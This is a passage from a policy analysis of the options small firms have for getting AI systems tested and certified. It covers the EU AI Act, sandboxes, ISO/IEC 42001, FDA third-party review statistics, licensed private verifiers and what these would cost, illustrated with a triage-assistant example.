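### Model makers and reusable parts

A model's maker can do safety work once that thousands of customers would otherwise each have to repeat. Besides providing the documentation and cooperation that the AI Act will require, it could publish the model's known failures in each field of use and keep old versions running for longer. The maker would pay for this at first and recover the cost through its prices.

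Companies would save a lot by sharing test cases. Judging the urgency of 600 emergency cases takes three physicians about 300 hours in total, which costs about €30,000 at an assumed €100 an hour. If 50 companies split the cost, each would pay about €600. Someone would have to keep some of the cases secret, though, or companies would tune their products to pass them.

The same applies to finished components. A specialist firm could sell a triage table written by doctors, which an assessor would check once and many companies would use. Smart cards already work roughly like this. One evaluator examines the chip, and whoever evaluates the software on it reuses the results.

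Reuse can go wrong. In New York, Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports that different employers had posted about the same vendor's tools, apparently from the same underlying analyses. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer's own hiring. Reuse is safe for a component that behaves the same everywhere, such as the doctors' table, but much less safe for a language model that interprets patients' messages, which differ from clinic to clinic. The triage company would still have to test the model with its own users.

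### Voluntary certificates

A company can already pay a certifier to audit it against ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI. The certifier checks whether the company has assigned responsibilities, assessed risks and reviewed its own performance. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for certifiers, including their auditors' competence.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence that the triage company manages AI in an orderly way, but almost no evidence that the assistant recognises severe asthma. It also doesn't give the legal presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard under the AI Act. Comparing certified companies with others wouldn't easily show whether certification makes products safer, because careful companies are more likely to apply for certification.

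In its September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, the UK government plans to improve assurers through a code of ethics and a skills framework, along with an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. It makes sense to develop the skills framework before a register of assurers, because a register is of little use until someone has defined what a competent assurer can do.

But the roadmap can't create demand. In New York, where the law provides for fines, Gerchick and colleagues could identify only 11 auditing firms and 31 organisations that had posted audits. One auditor graded tools as having "passed" various standards, and the researchers found no report in which it failed a tool. A voluntary certificate will matter most where a large buyer requires it. A hospital, for example, could refuse to buy a triage assistant without one. It could also require test results, which would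 be more useful.

### Sandboxes and shared testing

In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops and tests its system under an authority's supervision before selling it. The AI Act obliges every member state to set up or join one. Small companies get priority and normally pay nothing, so taxpayers bear the cost. An assessor must take the sandbox's final report into account, and a company that followed the authority's guidance in good faith won't face fines under the Act, though it remains liable for any harm.

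The advice may be the most valuable part of a sandbox. A notified body is not allowed to tell the triage company how to design its tests, but a sandbox authority can discuss them while there is still time to change them. The authority won't supply the doctors, though, and its staff need to understand language models. Many countries have been slow even to name their authorities.

The July 2026 amendments also opened real-world testing outside sandboxes to AI in regulated products. The triage company could therefore run a trial with real patients before certification. That would be closer to everyday use than the trial by Bean and colleagues, in which members of the public worked through written scenarios. The European Union added that other laws on such testing still apply, so the company would also have to follow the medical device rules on clinical studies.

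The AI Office may run an EU-wide sandbox, which the Commission's proposal planned for 2028, and small firms would get priority there too. But it is open only to systems that the AI Office supervises, which excludes the triage company because it builds on someone else's model.

Shared testing facilities address the scarcest part more directly. Since 2023 the EU and national governments have funded four networks of these facilities, covering health, farming and food, manufacturing, and cities. A small company can use their equipment, data and specialists at a reduced price. The ideal facility for the triage company would have a large bank of secret test cases, a panel of doctors and a pool of ordinary people willing to act as patients.

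The original five-year funding runs out around the time the AI Act's high-risk rules begin. A facility also tests the version it receives, so the company would have to come back whenever the model changed. A permanent service that reran the same cases on each new version for a small fee would suit a small company better than a single large project.

### Review by a public regulator

In the United States, the regulator itself decides whether most new medium- or high-risk devices may go on sale. Manufacturers pay it a fee, which was $19,870 for the most common procedure in 2023, or a quarter of that for a small business. The regulator gains nothing by pleasing a particular applicant, and it can talk to companies early about the evidence they will need.

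Regulators run short of staff too. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has kept the FDA's oversight of medical products on its High-Risk List since 2009, partly because of staffing problems.

In 1997, Congress tried to reduce the FDA's workload by letting accredited private organisations do the first review of simpler devices. The manufacturer pays the organisation, which sends its recommendation to the FDA, and the FDA decides. The FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* covers October 2022 to September 2025.

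| Submissions by the year the FDA accepted them | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the FDA | 77 | 68 | 67 |
| Closed so far | 77 | 67 | 50 |
| Outside reviewer recommended clearance | 77 | 67 | 50 |
| FDA cleared the device | 64 | 60 | 46 |
| FDA refused | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Withdrawn, deleted or other | 9 | 6 | 4 |

The outside reviewers recommended clearance in all 194 closed cases. This is weak evidence of leniency, because manufacturers fix faults during the outside review, and those who can't may give up before the file reaches the FDA. The FDA's response is better evidence. It refused five of the devices, which would otherwise have gone on sale, and sent 48 requests for more information, roughly one for every four files.

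Even with a public regulator checking everything, the programme has stayed very small. The FDA clears about 3,000 devices a year through this procedure, and outside reviewers handle just over 2% of them. Two organisations submitted 204 of the 212 files. In 2021 the FDA withdrew recognition from another organisation after it misrepresented who had signed off its reviews. The programme also excludes devices that have no similar predecessor on the market, which rules out many new AI products.

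The check takes up public staff time. For outside reviews that ended in a yes or no, the FDA's part took a median of about 27 days, after the outside reviewer had typically spent two or three months on the file. If the FDA repeats much of the review, it saves little work, but if it stops checking, it loses the information that makes the outside reviewers' recommendations trustworthy. Thoroughly rechecking a random sample would be a reasonable compromise, and is close to what worked in Gujarat.

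### Licensed private verifiers

Some American legislators want private bodies to do this work for AI without a regulator deciding each case. The state would license the verifiers and set the outcomes they must achieve, and AI companies would choose and pay one. The best-known version is California's Senate Bill 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. It would have given developers with a verifier's certificate a defence against some injury lawsuits. The legislature did not pass the bill that year, and supporters have since promoted the idea elsewhere under the name "independent verification organisations".

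Verifiers could move faster than a government because they could pay specialists more and update their tests without waiting for a new law. They would also compete, which might produce better tests or, as with New York's garages, easier ones. The AI companies would choose and pay their verifiers, so the problem of who assigns and pays the auditor would remain.

There is no track record, so the closest evidence comes from the schemes above. DCWP couldn't tell good bias audits from bad ones, but the FDA could spot weak files because it had its own reviewers. A state that licensed verifiers without hiring experts to recheck their work would probably end up in DCWP's position. A defence against lawsuits would make this worse, since an injured person might lose a claim because of a certificate that nobody had checked.

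### Liability and insurance

Lawsuits can push companies towards any of these options, because a firm that must pay for harm has a reason to buy testing. They can also discourage testing, as in New York, where an employer that looks for bias creates evidence against itself. Lawmakers could limit the use of honest test results in court, or make a lack of testing count against a defendant. The second change is simpler for a small firm, if courts expect testing in proportion to the risk.

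Insurers could add a record of claims from many firms, which no single small customer has. They could demand a pinned model version or a minimum set of tests and charge less to firms that comply. Until they have enough claims to learn from, they will mostly be guessing at the price.

### What a small firm would pay

The AI Act now lets small firms use a simplified form for their technical documentation and requires notified bodies to accept it. Notified bodies must also consider a provider's size when they set fees.

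The original Act let only microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees, use a simpler quality management system, so the ten-person triage company would not have qualified. The July 2026 amendments extended this option to all small and medium-sized firms.

This will help a CV-filtering software company, which assesses itself and may never have written down its procedures. It will help the triage company less, because medical device law requires a full quality management system anyway. Even with simplification, both companies must still manage risks, test their systems and monitor them.

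The European Commission estimated that its original proposal would save a total of €297 million to €433 million across businesses, public bodies and everyone else. Even if all of this went to companies, it would average less than €20 for each of the EU's more than 20 million small firms. But most of those firms would never have had these costs, so the few that provide high-risk systems could still save a useful sum.

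Testing is a bigger problem for the triage company than paperwork. The 150 hours of physicians' time behind its 1 in 100 claim would cost €15,000 at the same assumed rate, and the company would still need a trial with ordinary users. Simplified forms would not reduce this work. A free sandbox place and a shared bank of cases would save the company much more money than lighter documentation.

The employer with 80 CVs would not use any of these services. Its cheapest protection is to buy a recruitment tool from a vendor that can spread the cost of assessing the tool over all its customers. The employer would still have to read the instructions and check some of the rejected CVs.
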